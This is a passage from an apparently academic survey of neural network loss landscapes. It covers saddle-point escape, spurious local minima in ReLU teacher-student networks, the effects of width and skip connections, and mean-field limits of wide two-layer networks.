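A small random push removes this slowness. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses perturbed gradient descent, which takes ordinary steps until the gradient norm falls below a threshold. The algorithm then adds a random vector, drawn uniformly from a small ball of radius r, and takes a fixed number of further ordinary steps. If the loss has not dropped by a set amount by then, it stops and returns the point it had reached before the push.

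The guarantee concerns approximate second-order critical points. It assumes that the Hessian is also Lipschitz, with constant ρ. For a tolerance ε, the returned point has a gradient no longer than ε and no Hessian eigenvalue below −√(ρε). With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds such a point in a number of steps of order

L(F(θ_0) − F*)/ε² × log⁴(NLΔ/(ε²δ)),

where θ_0 is the start, F* is the lowest loss and Δ is any upper bound on F(θ_0) − F*. Without the logarithm, this is the standard bound for plain descent to reach a gradient of length ε, at a saddle or anywhere else. Escaping saddles therefore costs only a logarithmic factor in N, whereas an earlier analysis, with noise at every step, needed at least N⁴ steps.

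The proof compares two starting points in the ball that differ only along the direction of most negative curvature. If they are more than about δr/(2√N) apart, descent amplifies the difference so quickly that at least one of them must escape. The points that get stuck therefore form a thin, curved layer, at most δr/√N thick in that direction. The cross-section of an N-dimensional ball is roughly √(N/2π)/r times its volume, so the layer fills at most about 0.4δ of the ball. On the function of Du and colleagues, each push restores the coordinates that have shrunk, and descent escapes every saddle in about the same time.

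To turn this into a statement about minima, Jin and colleagues need a stronger assumption than strict saddles. They assume that every point has a gradient of at least a fixed positive length, has a Hessian eigenvalue below −γ for a fixed γ > 0, or lies within a fixed distance of a local minimum. The running time depends on these constants, so a landscape theorem that shows only that negative curvature exists does not yield a polynomial bound.

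They verify the stronger condition for minimising ‖UUᵀ − M‖²/2, where M has rank r and U has r columns. The columns of U correspond to the weight vectors of a network with quadratic activation. Even from the saddle U = 0, the algorithm gets within ε of a global minimum in about rκ⁴ + κ log(1/ε) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the ratio of the largest singular value of M to the r-th largest. If r, the number of columns, exceeds the rank of M, the r-th singular value is zero and the bound becomes infinite. The landscape theorem for quadratic networks needs at least d neurons, so the two results overlap only when M has full rank and the width is exactly d.

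Practitioners rarely add such noise deliberately, but stochastic gradient descent is noisy anyway. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) shows that a version with added perturbations needs about ε⁻⁴ steps, or N times as many if the gradients on single examples are not Lipschitz. The sampling noise alone may not suffice. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theory of noisy descent requires variance in every direction, which sampling examples often fails to provide. If all weights of a multilayer linear network are zero, for instance, every single example has zero gradient, and sampling adds no noise at all. (Mean-field proofs also use noise, but mainly to obtain convergence rates.)

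### Saddles without negative curvature

Adding a third factor to the smallest example gives the loss (abc − 1)²/2. Its critical points are the global minima, where abc = 1, and the three coordinate axes, where the loss is 1/2. At the point (a, 0, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues 0, a and −a, so the saddle is strict unless a = 0. At the origin the Hessian is zero, and only the third-order term −abc lowers the loss.

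This makes escape slower. With a = b = c = t, gradient flow obeys t′ = t²(1 − t³), so leaving the origin from t = ε takes time of about 1/ε, compared with log(1/ε) for two factors. For ε = 0.001, that is about 1,000 units of time instead of 7.

The avoidance theorem does not cover non-strict saddles, and its conclusion fails for some of them. For example, gradient flow on θ_1³ + … + θ_N³ converges to the origin, a non-strict saddle, from every start with positive coordinates. The loss (abc − 1)²/2 also has a non-strict saddle at the origin, but gradient flow almost always avoids it because a² − b² and b² − c² are conserved. A trajectory can converge to the origin only if |a| = |b| = |c| at the start, which has probability zero when the initialization is drawn from a density. This argument relies on the special structure of the loss, and an efficient method that works in general is unlikely,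 since Lee and colleagues note that even deciding whether the origin is a local minimum of a quartic polynomial is co-NP-complete.

Achour and colleagues classify all critical points of deep linear networks with squared error, under mild assumptions on the data. They determine whether a saddle is strict from the ranks of products of neighbouring weight matrices. The three-factor loss shows why these partial products matter. At (a, 0, 0), moving b and c together changes the output at second order because a is non-zero. At the origin, the output changes only at third order because all three factors are zero.

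Non-strict saddles occur only where the network computes the best linear fit of some rank r below the width of the narrowest layer. For example, suppose that the labels equal the inputs, the matrix Σ from the previous section has eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, and every layer has width at least 3. The possible losses at non-strict saddles are 14, 5 and 1, for ranks 0, 1 and 2. A saddle that fits only the eigenvector for 4 has loss 10 and is always strict. Some saddles with loss 14, 5 or 1 are also strict, so we can't tell how hard a saddle is to leave from its loss alone.

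Achour and colleagues trained linear networks of depth 5 on random data with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. They started training at a distance from a saddle of about 10% of its norm. Adam left strict saddles quickly but often stayed on a plateau near non-strict ones for many epochs. Someone watching the loss could have mistaken such a plateau for a global minimum.

A saddle has order k if derivatives of order k + 1 are the lowest that show a direction in which the loss decreases, so strict saddles have order 1. Innocenti, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?*, note that the all-zero saddle of a linear network has order equal to the number of hidden layers. They prove that predictive coding, a training method that adjusts the neurons' activities before the weights, makes this saddle strict at any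 depth. For the network abc, where c is the last layer's weight, and one example with input and label 1, the method minimises (abc − 1)²/(2(1 + c² + b²c²)). Near the origin this is about (1 − c²)/2, which curves downward in c. The flatness of the saddle therefore depends on the training objective as well as on the network and the data.

### Following the trajectory

Flat saddles do no harm if training never comes near them. In 2018 Arora, Cohen, Golowich and Hu proved that gradient descent on deep linear networks converges to a global minimum at a linear rate, meaning that the excess loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Their theorem requires that no hidden layer be narrower than both the input and the output, and it puts two conditions on the start:

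- The weights are approximately balanced, so that W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} ≈ W_jW_jᵀ for neighbouring layers.
- The initial loss is lower than the loss of any network whose overall matrix is rank-deficient.

Descent with suitable steps never raises the loss, so the overall matrix never becomes rank-deficient. Balance spreads the matrix's singular values evenly over the layers, so no layer comes close to losing rank, and the gradient stays large as long as the error is large.

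For the three-factor loss, the only rank-deficient product is 0, where the loss is 1/2, so the condition on the loss requires the initial product p_0 to lie between 0 and 2. If a = b = c and p_0 < 1, the product p = abc obeys p′ = 3p^(4/3)(1 − p) under gradient flow. Since p only rises, its distance from 1 shrinks at least as fast as e^(−3p_0^(4/3)t). The condition on the loss cannot simply be dropped, because with two factors, the starts with a = −b are perfectly balanced and violate only this condition, yet they lead to the saddle.

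A linear rate can still be extremely slow. For k equal factors the guaranteed rate is k·p_0^(2−2/k), or about 10⁻²⁸ for the earlier chain of 50 factors that start at 1/2. The theorem is therefore compatible with the exponential times that Shamir proved for such chains in 2018. According to Achour and colleagues, Shamir also observed the slowdown experimentally in wider networks. They add that a later theorem gives polynomial time for standard Gaussian starts if the layers are wide enough. They interpret its proof as showing that, in sufficiently wide networks, descent from these starts meets no non-strict saddles.

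The condition on the loss is also hard to meet. A small random start satisfies it only with some positive probability, and for networks with a single output, Arora and colleagues had to design a special random start to satisfy it with constant probability.

### A benign landscape with unlearnable targets

Landscape theorems for linear networks hold for any labels. But neural networks can represent some functions that gradient descent provably cannot learn in polynomial time, so a theorem that treats all targets alike cannot explain why training is fast on the targets that matter. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) turn this objection into a theorem in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. They look for a model that is simple enough to analyse but, unlike linear networks, contains hard targets and computes them efficiently.

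Their model is the tree tensor network. Each node of a tree holds an array of weights that defines a multilinear map, meaning a map that is linear in each input separately, as (x, y) ↦ xy is. Each node passes its output vector to its parent. If the tree is a chain, the model is a deep linear network. If the tree branches, its nodes can act as logic gates. With the bits 0 and 1 encoded as the vectors e_0 = (1, 0) and e_1 = (0, 1), a node for a gate such as AND maps (e_a, e_b) to the vector for the gate's output. A tree with one node per gate can then compute any Boolean formula that uses each variable once, with vectors of length 2 on every edge.

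One such formula is parity, which determines whether an odd number of chosen bits equal 1. Kearns proved in 1998 that no algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data can efficiently learn parities when the chosen subset of the n input bits is unknown. (In the rest of this section, n counts input bits, not training examples.) Full-batch gradient descent is such an algorithm, because each gradient is an average over the data. Tree tensor networks can represent every parity, so gradient descent on them must take more than polynomially many steps for some parities.

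Furman and colleagues prove that if some setting of the weights represents the target exactly, every minimum-norm local minimum of the population squared error is global. A minimum-norm point has the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that compute the same function. They show that having minimum norm is equivalent to a balance condition like the one for linear networks. Gradient flow preserves this balance, and weight decay drives any imbalance to zero exponentially fast. Without the norm condition, they still show that every non-optimal point has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases. They also prove that any critical point other than a global minimum has a rank deficiency, meaning that some node uses fewer dimensions of an edge than the edge provides.

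The proof constructs an explicit path out of the saddle. At a minimum-norm point, if an edge has spare dimensions, the weights along them are zero in both nodes it joins. The path takes a connected group of K nodes joined by such edges and moves them all at once, by an amount t, into the spare dimensions. If only some of the nodes moved, a zero on a neighbouring node would cancel the change. Moving all K changes the output by t^K times a tensor that can be chosen to reduce the error, so the loss falls by an amount of order t^K. The origin of (abc − 1)²/2 is an example with K = 3.

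Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the theorem on local minima and the one on rank deficiency. Language models generated the formal proofs, and the human authors checked that the formal statements match those in the paper.

Each premise is needed. In a network with three leaves around one central node, Furman and colleagues construct a spurious local minimum with loss 1/2 and squared norm 14, although other weights compute the same function with squared norm 8. Because of the extra weights in the centre, any step toward learning the missing term causes larger errors elsewhere. Some networks that cannot represent the target, or that contain a loop, also have spurious local minima. Losses other than squared error can create spurious critical points even in two-layer linear networks.

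The remaining possible obstacles are flat saddles, and Furman and colleagues find one for the parity of all n bits. They arrange n − 1 nodes in a balanced binary tree, with two input bits at each leaf, and set every weight to 1/2. The network then outputs 1/2 for both answers, whatever the input. Moving a small distance r from this point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), so the saddle has order at least n/2.

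This happens because a leaf that still has its original weights passes on no information about its two bits, and parity is completely unpredictable if even one bit is missing. All n/2 leaves and the root must therefore change before the loss can improve. For 32 bits the exponent is 17, so at a distance of 0.1 the possible gain is about 10⁻¹⁷ times a constant that depends on n. Numerical checks for n = 4 and n = 8 suggest that the true order is n − 2.

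This saddle is a plausible cause of the hardness, but the link is unproven. Kearns's theorem concerns a class of targets, and the saddle belongs to only one of them. The saddle result, which the Lean verification does not cover, bounds the loss nearby but not the time that descent needs. Furman and colleagues also do not prove that training passes near the saddle, and they acknowledge that noise could help descent escape if enough directions led downhill.

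By the theorem of Jin and colleagues, perturbed gradient descent would find a global minimum in polynomial time if all saddles were strict, with curvature bounded away from zero by an inverse polynomial in n and the other constants equally well behaved. That would contradict Kearns's result, because perturbed gradient descent also learns only from averages. For the hard targets, some of these constants must therefore deteriorate faster than any polynomial in n, even though no minimum-norm local minimum is spurious.

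To explain fast training, a landscape proof would need a quantity that is favourable for ordinary targets and unfavourable for parities, much as κ measures difficulty in matrix factorisation. It might still miss effects that depend on the path training takes. Arora, Cohen and Hazan found that adding redundant linear layers to a linear model can speed up gradient descent, even though this replaces a convex loss with a non-convex one that has saddles.

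## Bad local minima in nonlinear networks and the effect of width

Networks with the activation functions used in practice do not share the benign landscapes of linear and quadratic networks. Researchers have constructed spurious local minima for almost all of these functions, in some cases at every width. In experiments, however, adding a few neurons often makes gradient descent far more likely to reach a global minimum. These findings are compatible because gradient descent from a random initialization may rarely converge to the spurious minima.

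### ReLU networks that learn from ReLU networks

In a teacher-student model, the labels come from a fixed network, the teacher, and training adjusts another network, the student, to match it. Let the teacher have k neurons with weight vectors v_1, …, v_k, and let the student have m neurons with weight vectors w_1, …, w_m. All outer weights equal 1, σ is the ReLU, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. The population loss is

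F_m = ½ E[(σ(w_1·x) + … + σ(w_m·x) − σ(v_1·x) − … − σ(v_k·x))²].

If m ≥ k, the student can represent the teacher exactly, so the lowest possible loss is 0 and every local minimum with positive loss is spurious.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, took a teacher whose weight vectors are orthogonal and of length 1. They proved with computer assistance that the loss has spurious local minima for m = k and every k from 6 to 20. They had no formula for these minima, so they located them numerically and then proved that an exact minimum lies nearby:

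1. Gradient descent runs from a random start until the gradient is almost zero.
2. Exact arithmetic gives an upper bound ε on the gradient's length at the final point, a lower bound λ > 0 on the Hessian's eigenvalues there, and a bound B on the third derivatives around it.
3. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least −εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6. If ε is small enough, this is positive at some small distance r. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius r than at its centre, so the lowest point of the ball lies in its interior and is a local minimum.
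4. The loss at the centre is too high to fall to zero within the distance r, so the minimum is spurious.

For k = 6, r is about 10⁻⁷. The loss at the minimum is about 0.025, compared with 3.9 for a student that always outputs 0. To two decimals, the weight vectors are

w_1 = −0.60v_1 + 0.22(v_2 + … + v_6),
w_2 = 0.99v_2 + 0.31v_1 − 0.05(v_3 + … + v_6),

and w_3 to w_6 have the same form as w_2. Five neurons nearly match five teacher neurons. The remaining one points away from v_1, and the other five make up for it by leaning towards v_1.

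These minima persist in any higher input dimension. They also exist when the teacher's weight vectors are random Gaussian vectors, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows.

Safran and Shamir also measured how often training ends in such a minimum, using 1,000 random starts for each pair of widths. For m = k, 0.3% of runs did so at k = 6, 34.6% at k = 10 and 94% at k = 20. With one extra neuron, the share was 0.1% at k = 8 and 49.1% at k = 19. With two or more extra neurons, no run ended in a spurious minimum, but the experiments only went up to m = 20.

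### Spurious minima however wide the network

A student with k or k + 1 neurons is narrow, but spurious minima can also exist in networks with more neurons than training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) showed this in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, disproving a classical theorem that two-layer sigmoid networks of that width have no spurious minima. They had first conjectured a similar result and proved it for one and two training examples. Their proof failed for three, which led them to a counterexample.

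A small example shows how a bad local minimum can arise. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1/2, 2 and 1/2, and neurons of the form σ(wx + b), where σ(z) = log(1 + e^z) is the softplus function. Softplus is convex, so if every outer weight is positive, the network's output is a convex function of x. Its value at 0 is then at most the average of its values at −1 and 1. The best fit under this restriction is the constant 1, which has an empirical loss of 1/4. A network with zero inner weights and suitable positive outer weights computes this constant. Small changes to its weights keep the outer weights positive and so cannot lower the loss, which makes this network a local minimum at any width. The minimum is spurious because a network of three or more neurons can fit the labels exactly if some outer weights are negative.

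Ding and colleagues prove three general results:

- The activation has a point where its value, slope and curvature are all non-zero, as sigmoid and softplus do. Then for almost all inputs with n > d(d + 3)/2, some choice of labels creates a spurious minimum. This holds at any depth and width, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two neurons.
- The activation is linear on some interval, as ReLU is, and every hidden layer is wider than the input. Then for almost all inputs and labels with n > d + 1, there is a local minimum with positive loss. It is spurious whenever the network is able to fit the data.
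- The network has one input, one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and m ≥ n > 5. Then for almost all inputs, the labels that create a spurious minimum fill a region of positive volume.

The ReLU result holds because a network whose neurons all operate on the linear part of their activation behaves locally like a linear network, so the best linear fit is a local minimum. The result for smooth activations is more fragile, because its labels depend on the inputs and a small random change to the labels could destroy the construction. It still refutes the classical theorem, which allowed any labels. Ding and colleagues conclude that the absence of spurious minima cannot explain why width helps, but they do not conclude that wide networks are hard to train.

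### What width guarantees instead

Sufficient width does guarantee weaker properties. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) studies one of these, the absence of spurious valleys. The sublevel set at level c contains all parameter settings with loss at most c, and a spurious valley is a connected component of such a set that contains no global minimum. If a landscape has no spurious valleys, every starting point has a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

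Nguyen proved in 2019 that for certain deep networks with a very wide layer, every sublevel set is connected, which is slightly stronger than having no spurious valleys. For example, the sublevel sets of (ab − 1)²/2 below 1/2 have two pieces, one around each branch of ab = 1, but neither piece is a spurious valley because both contain global minima. Li, Ding and Sun proved that wide networks with any continuous activation have no bad basins. A basin is a closed and bounded set of parameter settings whose loss is lower than that of all nearby settings outside it, and it is bad if its loss is above the global minimum. Having no bad basins is slightly weaker than having no spurious valleys, because a valley may slope down forever without containing a basin.

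Petersen and Zech prove that two-layer networks with m ≥ n have no spurious valleys. They introduce the result as one about spurious local minima, but the proposition covers only valleys. Proofs of this kind construct the path explicitly. Let Φ be the n × m matrix whose column j lists the outputs of neuron j on the training examples.

1. Suppose that Φ has rank n. Then some choice of outer weights produces the outputs of a global minimum. Moving the outer weights to that choice in a straight line never raises the loss, because the loss is convex in them.
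2. Suppose that Φ has lower rank. Then some column is a combination of the others. The outer weight of that neuron can shrink to zero while the other outer weights adjust to keep the output constant.
3. The neuron now contributes nothing, so its inner weights can move anywhere at no cost. For a suitable activation, some position raises the rank of Φ by one. Repeating steps 2 and 3 leads to step 1.

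Most of this path is flat, and gradient descent does not move along flat paths. A simple example is the loss (1 − max(w, 0))² of a single ReLU neuron, which Ding and colleagues use to illustrate a spurious minimum. It equals 1 for all w ≤ 0, falls to 0 at w = 1 and rises again. Every sublevel set is an interval that contains w = 1, so the sublevel sets are connected and the loss has no spurious valleys or bad basins. But the gradient is zero for w < 0, so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

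A smooth activation does not remove the problem. In the softplus example, a flat path leads away from the constant network at any width of at least 2. One outer weight can fall below zero while another rises to compensate, and then the neuron with the negative outer weight can bend the output towards the labels. Gradient flow started close to the constant network does not follow this path, and converges to a nearby point with a loss of at least 1/4.

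For the population loss, the required width depends on what Venturi and colleagues call the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the dimension of the space spanned by the functions that single neurons can compute. For quadratic activation it is d(d + 1)/2, the number of free entries of a symmetric d × d matrix. When the intrinsic dimension is finite, sufficiently wide networks have no spurious valleys for any data distribution. When it is infinite, as for ReLU, some distributions create spurious valleys at every width. Venturi and colleagues add that in wide networks these valleys occur only at low loss and that training avoids them with high probability.

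### How an extra neuron turns a minimum into a saddle

The theorems about valleys need widths of order n or more, so they do not explain why one or two extra neurons helped so much in the teacher-student experiments. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) offers an explanation based on splitting neurons.

At a spurious minimum of the narrow network, we can replace one neuron w by two neurons αw and (1 − α)w, with 0 < α < 1. The output does not change, and the new point is still a critical point. Let r(x) be the student's output minus the teacher's. For a unit vector u, let c(u) be the average of r(x)(u·x)² over the inputs on the neuron's boundary w·x = 0, multiplied by a positive constant that depends on the length of w.

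In the narrow network, moving w in the direction u gives the loss a curvature of 1/2 + c(u), where the 1/2 comes from the change in the neuron's output over the whole half-space where it is active. In the wider network, the two halves of the split neuron can move in opposite directions, u and −u. Their changes cancel wherever both are active, and the curvature is c(u)/(α(1 − α)). If c(u) is between −1/2 and 0 for some u, the loss curves upward along u before the split and downward along the opposing movement after it, so the minimum becomes a strict saddle.

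The sign of c(u) depends on the other student neurons, which each add a positive term, and on the teacher neurons, which each add a negative one. Each term is proportional to the neuron's length and to the sine of its angle with w. Safran and colleagues prove that if m ≤ k and the lengths of the student's weight vectors sum to at most k, then splitting at least one of the neurons turns the minimum into a saddle. They could not prove that all minima satisfy this bound on the lengths, so they tested it with 500 random starts for each m = k between 6 and 100, plus 100 starts with much longer weight vectors. Every minimum they found satisfied the bound, and splitting any of its neurons turned it into a saddle.

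Extra neurons also make the loss less well behaved near its global minima. For m = k there are k! isolated global minima, one for each way of matching students to teachers, and the Hessian's eigenvalues there are at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09. For m > k the global minima form continuous families, and the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a typical one. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality also fails. Suppose two student neurons each equal v_1/2 and turn by a small amount ε in opposite directions. The student's output changes only on a thin wedge of inputs, so the loss is of order ε³ while the squared gradient is of order ε⁴. Gradient descent near such a point can therefore be much slower than the geometric rate that the inequality would guarantee, even though width makes global minima easier to reach.

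### Discrete loss levels and random starts

The splitting argument applies to minima that a wide network inherits from a narrower one, but it does not rule out new minima. Safran and Shamir had already found a new minimum for k = 8 and m = 9. In it, two student neurons point away from v_8 in different directions, so they cannot be two parts of one split neuron.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, describe the minima of this model more systematically. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends on the weights only through the inner products w_i·w_j and w_i·v_j, and these follow a closed system of differential equations under gradient flow. For m = k = 17 there are 442 such inner products, however large d is. Huang and colleagues solve the equations numerically and compare the outcomes with a reduced set of equations for the fixed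 points, in which the students form two groups, those aligned with a teacher neuron and those pointing away from one.

For m = k, training ends at a few distinct loss levels. Each level corresponds to a different number of neurons that point away from a teacher neuron, while the aligned neurons compensate, as in the minimum for k = 6. The more neurons point away, the more the aligned ones have to compensate, until the configuration is no longer stable. The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for k = 17.

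| Neurons pointing away from a teacher neuron | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one neuron eliminates the minima with one misaligned neuron, which is consistent with the splitting argument. Minima with two or more misaligned neurons remain, and Huang and colleagues find that they are not split versions of narrower minima. These minima still exist at m = 19, but only 36 of the 10,000 runs ended in one. Safran and Shamir had found none in their 1,000 runs.

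The figure for m = 19 calls for some caution, because a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper reports that plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in only 77.50% of 10,000 runs at that width, and 64.18% at m = 18. The gap may come from runs that had not finished converging. When gradient descent also trained the outer weights, the shares were 67.91% at m = 18 and 99.48% at m = 19. Extra neurons help a great deal in all these counts, but the success rate with two extra neurons varies between them.

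They also leave open how many extra neurons a larger teacher requires. With one extra neuron, the share of runs that reached the global minimum fell from 99.7% at k = 8 to 44% at k = 19, so a fixed number of extra neurons may stop being enough as k grows.

### Removing the minima with a skip connection

A misaligned neuron can be stable because of the linear part of the ReLU. Since σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, each network is the sum of a linear function and a centred network with activation |z|/2. The linear function is odd in x and the centred network is even, so under a Gaussian distribution their errors are uncorrelated and the loss splits into two terms:

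F_m = C + ⅛‖(w_1 + … + w_m) − (v_1 + … + v_k)‖²,

where C is the loss of the centred student against the centred teacher. Because |w·x| is the same for w and −w, a neuron that points away from its teacher neuron contributes to C exactly what the opposite neuron would. In the minimum for k = 6, reversing w_1 would leave C unchanged and make the neuron point towards v_1. But it would raise the second term from less than 0.001 to about 0.28.

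A skip connection adds a trainable linear term b·x to the output. The vector b can cancel the whole linear mismatch, so at every local minimum the second term vanishes and only C remains. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) assume Gaussian inputs, a teacher with positive outer weights whose weight vectors lie in a common plane, and a student with a skip connection and m ≥ k. They prove that every local minimum of the population loss with non-negative student outer weights then has zero loss, for any input dimension.

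The proof assumes that there is a spurious minimum and narrows down what it could look like until nothing is left.

1. No student neuron has zero outer weight, because an idle neuron could turn to any direction that lowers the loss.
2. All student weight vectors lie in the teacher's plane. Since w and −w are equivalent in the centred network, each neuron corresponds to a line through the origin of that plane.
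3. Call a line a student line if the student has more total weight on it than the teacher, and a teacher line if the reverse holds. Every student neuron lies on a student line, and between any two neighbouring student lines there is at least one teacher line. There are therefore at most k student lines.
4. No two student neurons share a line, because turning them apart would lower the loss, as in the splitting argument. The m neurons therefore occupy m different lines, so m ≤ k, which rules out every student wider than the teacher.
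5. If m = k, student and teacher lines alternate, and an explicit formula gives a direction of negative curvature.

Generative AI did much of the proof search, and Lean has checked the results. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. Extending the proof to Safran and Shamir's orthogonal teachers would require removing it, since six orthogonal vectors don't fit in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a partial result for finite data. With accurate enough samples, a local minimum of the empirical loss has zero loss if it is also the lowest point within a fixed distance.

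### A trap at every width

Without the skip connection, some spurious minima remain at any width. Zimmermann and colleagues prove this for a teacher with two inputs and three neurons of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For m = 3, the student has a strict spurious minimum where its neurons have lengths 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60 and angles of about 320°, 190° and 65°. The loss there is about 0.004, compared with 0.97 for a student that always outputs 0.

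For larger m, the proof uses the splitting argument in reverse. In two dimensions a neuron can turn in only one direction, and c(u) is positive if the student total exceeds the teacher total. The student total is the sum, over the other student neurons, of each neuron's length times the absolute value of the sine of its angle to w. The teacher total is the same sum over the teacher neurons. For the neuron at 65°, the totals are 2.11 and 2.00, so c(u) is positive. Splitting this neuron into any number of parallel copies keeps the point a local minimum, so a bad local minimum exists at every width from 3 upward. For the other two neurons the totals are 1.65 against 1.80 and 1.27 against 1.58, so splitting either of them produces a saddle. The theorem of Safran and colleagues guarantees, for its orthogonal teachers, only that splitting some neuron produces a saddle, so an extra neuron in a different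 place may leave the point a local minimum.

Safran and Shamir conjectured that a sufficiently wide student might have no spurious minima. The trap refutes this for teachers in general, but it could still be true for orthogonal teachers. Zimmermann and colleagues also show that with two inputs and positive outer weights, the student's neurons have at most 2k distinct directions at a critical point, however wide the student is. If the student has far more than 2k neurons, most of them must therefore share a direction with another neuron at such a point.

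The trap shows that a bad minimum exists at every width, but not that random starts reach it. A wide student ends there only if all its neurons gather at three directions, and Zimmermann and colleagues make no claim about how often that happens. For m ≥ 4, the student can also escape without the loss ever rising. One copy of the split neuron can transfer its weight to another, turn towards a suitable teacher neuron without changing the loss, and then lower the loss by growing. Gradient descent doesn't take this route because the gradient is zero until the idle copy has turned far enough. A student that already had a neuron in that direction would not need to turn one, and infinite-width convergence proofs rely on initial distributions that supply such neurons.

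## Describing a wide network by a distribution of neurons

Mean-field theory takes the width m to infinity, so that a random initialization can include neurons in every direction. The equation for how their distribution changes during training follows from gradient flow on the loss of a finite network.

### From m neurons to one distribution

A neuron has d + 1 parameters θ = (a, w) and output φ(θ; x) = aσ(w·x). Under mean-field scaling, the network's output is the average of φ(θ_j; x) over its m neurons. The output and the loss therefore depend only on the empirical distribution μ_m, which puts mass 1/m at each θ_j. Any other distribution μ also defines a network, with output f_μ(x) = ∫φ(θ; x)μ(dθ).

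1. **Expand the loss.** For squared error, multiplying out ½E[(y − f_μ(x))²] gives

   F(μ) = ½E[y²] + ∫V(θ)μ(dθ) + ½∫∫U(θ, θ′)μ(dθ)μ(dθ′),

   where V(θ) = −E[yφ(θ; x)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[φ(θ; x)φ(θ′; x)]. V is low for neurons whose output correlates with the labels. U is high for pairs of neurons with similar outputs, so it pushes them apart. The loss of a finite network is F_m = F(μ_m).
2. **Find the first variation.** Adding a little mass at θ changes the loss at first order in proportion to F′(μ)(θ) = V(θ) + ∫U(θ, θ′)μ(dθ′), which equals E[(f_μ(x) − y)φ(θ; x)].
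3. **Find each neuron's velocity.** The gradient of F_m with respect to θ_j is ∇F′(μ_m)(θ_j)/m. The factor 1/m would slow every neuron down as the network grows, so mean-field theory speeds up time by a factor of m. Neuron j then moves with velocity −∇F′(μ_m)(θ_j), and the other neurons affect it only through μ_m.
4. **Follow the mass.** Since neurons cannot jump or vanish, the density at a point changes only by the net flow of neurons into it. This gives the continuity equation

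   ∂_tμ_t = div(μ_t∇F′(μ_t)).

The width does not appear in this equation. As Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, point out, a finite network already solves it, starting from m point masses, and the infinite network solves the same equation from a smooth starting distribution μ_0. (The equation describes steepest descent of F, which is convex in μ, when W2 measures the distance between distributions.)

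When m is large, the best network with m neurons is also nearly as good as the best infinite one. If μ* minimises F, then m neurons drawn independently from μ* have an expected loss that exceeds F(μ*) by at most ∫U(θ, θ)μ*(dθ)/(2m). Mei and colleagues use this to show that the minimum loss with m neurons differs from the minimum of F by at most a constant divided by m.

The smallest example from earlier, a linear neuron with output aw and one training example with input and label 1, has an exact solution in this limit. Let p be the average of aw over all neurons. Then F′(μ)(a, w) = (p − 1)aw, so a changes at the rate (1 − p)w and w at the rate (1 − p)a. Every neuron's a + w therefore grows by a common factor e^s, and its a − w shrinks by the same factor. If a and w start as independent standard Gaussians, p = (e^(2s) − e^(−2s))/2, and training ends at p = 1, where e^s is about 1.55. The final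 distribution is a Gaussian stretched by 1.55 along the line a = w and compressed to 0.64 of its original width along a = −w. Neurons that start on the line a = −w shrink, as a single neuron would, but the other neurons bring the average output to 1, so the network reaches a loss of zero.

### What the limit theorems prove

The derivation shows that a finite network solves the continuity equation from its own starting points, but not that this solution stays close to the one that starts from μ_0. Each neuron's velocity depends on all the others, so small initial differences could spread.

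One way to compare a network of m neurons with the exact solution μ_t is a coupling argument. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) carry out a sharpened form of it in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*. In outline, the argument introduces m imaginary neurons that start at the same random positions as the real ones but move in the velocity field of μ_t. The imaginary neurons do not influence one another, so they remain independent draws from μ_t, and their average output differs from that of μ_t by about 1/√m.

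A real neuron's velocity differs from its imaginary twin's by at most this sampling error, which averages at most c/√m, plus a constant L times the sum of the neuron's own drift from its twin and the average drift δ over all neurons. The average drift therefore grows at a rate of at most 2Lδ + c/√m, so after time T it is at most c(e^(2LT) − 1)/(2L√m). For any fixed T, this bound goes to zero as m grows, so any few neurons behave like independent draws from μ_t in the limit. This property is called propagation of chaos.

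Four groups worked out versions of this limit in 2018, under considerably different assumptions: Mei and colleagues, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (*Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*), and Chizat and Bach (*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*).

| | Training method | Neurons | Start | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | stochastic gradient descent, one fresh example per step | bounded output; V and U have bounded, Lipschitz gradients | independent draws from μ_0 | explicit error bound |
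| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | stochastic gradient descent, one fresh example per step | bounded, twice differentiable σ; outer weights may be any size | independent draws; few very large weights | convergence in probability, without a rate |
| Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden | gradient flow, then stochastic descent with fresh batches | differentiable; inner weights stay in a compact set | independent draws; few very large outer weights | limit and size of the random deviations, by formal arguments |
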